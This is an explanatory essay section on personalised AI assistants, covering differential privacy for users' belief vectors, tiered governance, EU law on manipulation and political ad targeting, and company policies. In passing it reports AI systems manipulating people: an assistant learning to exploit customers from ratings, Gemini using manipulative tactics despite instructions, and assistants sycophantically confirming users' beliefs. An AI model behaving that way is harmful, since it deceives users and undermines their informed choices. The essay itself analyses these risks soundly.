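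Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee by adding randomness. In its simplest form, for any possible result of training,

P(result with Ruth's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Ruth's data)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A small ε means that the result reveals little about whether Ruth took part. To achieve this, developers usually limit how much each person can change the weights in a training step, then add random noise. This suits the parts that everyone shares. The noise makes predictions less accurate, and the loss tends to be greater for small groups, whose patterns are easier to drown out.

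Ruth's own vector is harder to protect because it is useful only if it depends on her data. She could randomise her answers to yes-or-no questions before sending them, giving her true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. With an ε of 1, she would answer truthfully 73 percent of the time. But each answer reveals a little more about her, so the values of ε add up. If she wants a total of 1 across 50 questions, each gets 0.02, and she answers truthfully only 50.5 percent of the time, which makes her answers almost pure noise. So although differential privacy can protect Ruth's contribution to a shared model, it can't give her an accurate vector while hiding her opinions from whoever holds it.

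### Three tiers of rules

Technical limits don't settle who decides what a personalised model may do. An early proposal by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, has three tiers, and a lower tier can't override a higher one. Law sets the outer limit, so nobody could personalise a model to incite genocide or produce child abuse material. Within that limit, each organisation sets its own rules. Users can adapt whatever remains, such as reading level and style.

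The middle tier covers most of the difficult cases. Kirk and colleagues expect one developer to allow a model with far-left or far-right values and another to allow only centrist positions, and they accept that profit may influence the choice. The proposal assigns responsibility for setting limits but does not specify what they should be. It also predates most of the experiments on personalised sycophancy and includes no test for whether a company has kept to its own limits.

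Since then, new rules have been added in some of the tiers. European rules on manipulation and political advertising have come into force, and the largest AI companies have published more detailed rules for their models. Kirk also led the team that collected the PRISM dataset, which many later experiments on personal preferences have used.

### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2025, with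 fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay other parts of the Act would not change these two bans.

These rules bind an operator who intends to manipulate. The first ban covers a system's effects as well as its aims, so it could also apply to an assistant that learned from customer ratings to exploit some customers, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, even if the operator did not intend it.

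The ban is harder to apply to political persuasion. The rail company's false hint about Ruth's bus pass is deceptive, but a regulator would also have to show that it led her to a particular decision and was likely to cause significant harm. A change in her opinion may not be enough. The ban would be even harder to apply to an assistant that merely agrees with Colin. The Act also forbids using biometric data to sort people by their political opinions or religion, but survey answers and forum posts aren't biometric data.

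The EU's regulation on political advertising restricts targeting more directly. Since October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained their explicit consent for that purpose. The regulation also forbids profiling based on special categories of data, such as political opinions and religious beliefs, even with consent. A campaign that used Ruth's belief vector to choose her advertisements would probably break this ban.

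The regulation covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence votes or legislation, so it could apply to the rail company's campaign. It is less clear how the rules apply to a chatbot that changes its arguments as Ruth talks, because they mainly address who receives an advertisement. They don't cover an ordinary assistant whose answers drift towards its user's politics without any campaign being involved. The rules have also kept honest campaigns from advertising through Google and Meta in the EU, because both companies stopped carrying political advertising there rather than comply.

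In the United States, a 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Banyas and colleagues take this to mean that factual answers should stay the same whoever asks. The order concerns government purchases, so it gives Colin no right to a consistent answer from the assistant on his phone.

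Enforcement is difficult in every case. A regulator who sees one message can't tell whether the system used a vector to select it, and Ruth doesn't know what the company would have sent to someone else. Investigators would need the operator's records, or the ability to run its system with different vectors. They could then use the results of the consistency test as evidence against an unwilling operator, and the test would no longer be one that only careful developers run on their own systems.

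### What the companies allow

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban political campaigning and lobbying, along with uses that manipulate or deceive people. The 2025 editions of its Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave, are narrower. They allow persuasive political writing for a broad audience but forbid content meant to manipulate the views of particular individuals or groups. They also require models to give the same facts however a user phrases a factual question.

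Anthropic relaxed its rules in September 2025, replacing a general ban on campaign material with a ban on deceptive or disruptive political uses and the targeting of voters. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 allows Claude to influence beliefs through evidence and sound argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Google's policy for generative AI forbids misleading claims about democratic processes. Google also says Gemini shouldn't express a particular opinion unless the user asks for one, which allows for users who want it to argue from their side.

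OpenAI and Google DeepMind also treat the danger of persuasion differently. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks for severe risks and chose to handle it through its other policies. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework for severe risks.

These policies can stop a customer from running an openly manipulative campaign if the company notices. But a request for a persuasive message may look ordinary, and models don't always follow instructions. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics despite an instruction not to deceive.

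The policies restrict learned vectors even less. To attach a soft prefix, an operator needs access to the model's embeddings, which a hosted chatbot doesn't normally provide. Most experiments with these vectors therefore used models that anyone can download, such as Llama and Qwen. Someone who runs a copy on their own computers doesn't need an account that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could suspend. The operator could also use the vector only to choose what to ask for, then have a hosted model write a message that appears general. The law is the main remaining safeguard against such an operator.

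### Should people be free to choose a model that shares their views?

Kirk and colleagues present the case for freedom as one of autonomy and respect for different values. Another argument for it is that people already choose newspapers and friends that agree with them. John Stuart Mill's principle that society should restrict people only to prevent harm to others would allow Ruth to have an assistant that argues for public railways. The opposing case is that millions of such choices could harm everyone by dividing people into groups that no longer hear each other or share the same facts.

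There is still little evidence for that wider harm. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a language model for advice every day for five days, with or without personalisation. Several changes in how people interacted with AI came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. Five days is too short to rule out a slow effect on political beliefs. But anyone who wants to ban models that share their users' politics should first show that this sharing causes the harm, since a ban wouldn't remove the effects of using an assistant every day.

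Freedom of choice is also a weak defence of a vector the user did not choose. If Ruth asks for an assistant that shares her view of the railways, she knows what she is getting and can change her mind. A vector trained on her answers may also make the assistant share her view of immigration, which she did not ask for. Kirk and colleagues distinguish these explicit and implicit routes, and do not claim that a personalised model will serve interests its user would endorse on reflection. A reasonable default would be to infer tone and reading level, but adopt a political or religious outlook only when the user asks.

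Choi and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. This works well for Ruth's politics and for secret persuasion, which she would reject if she knew about it, but it works badly for Colin, who might be delighted if an assistant confirmed his beliefs about vaccines. His approval can't make the answer true, and other people may suffer if he acts on it. Personalisation therefore needs a limit on factual claims that users can't switch off, though they can reasonably have much more freedom to choose which values an assistant argues from.

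Someone still has to decide which claims count as settled facts. Companies now make most of these decisions, and users have little say. Governments have more democratic authority, but a government that defines neutrality can also favour its own side. One way to limit the power of both would be to publish the questions and answers used in consistency tests, with the evidence for each, and let outside experts and the public challenge them. Questions about the measles vaccine would be easy to include, but a question such as whether immigration lowers wages would be much harder. The answer depends on the country, the workers and the period, so a test that allowed only one answer would mislead people.
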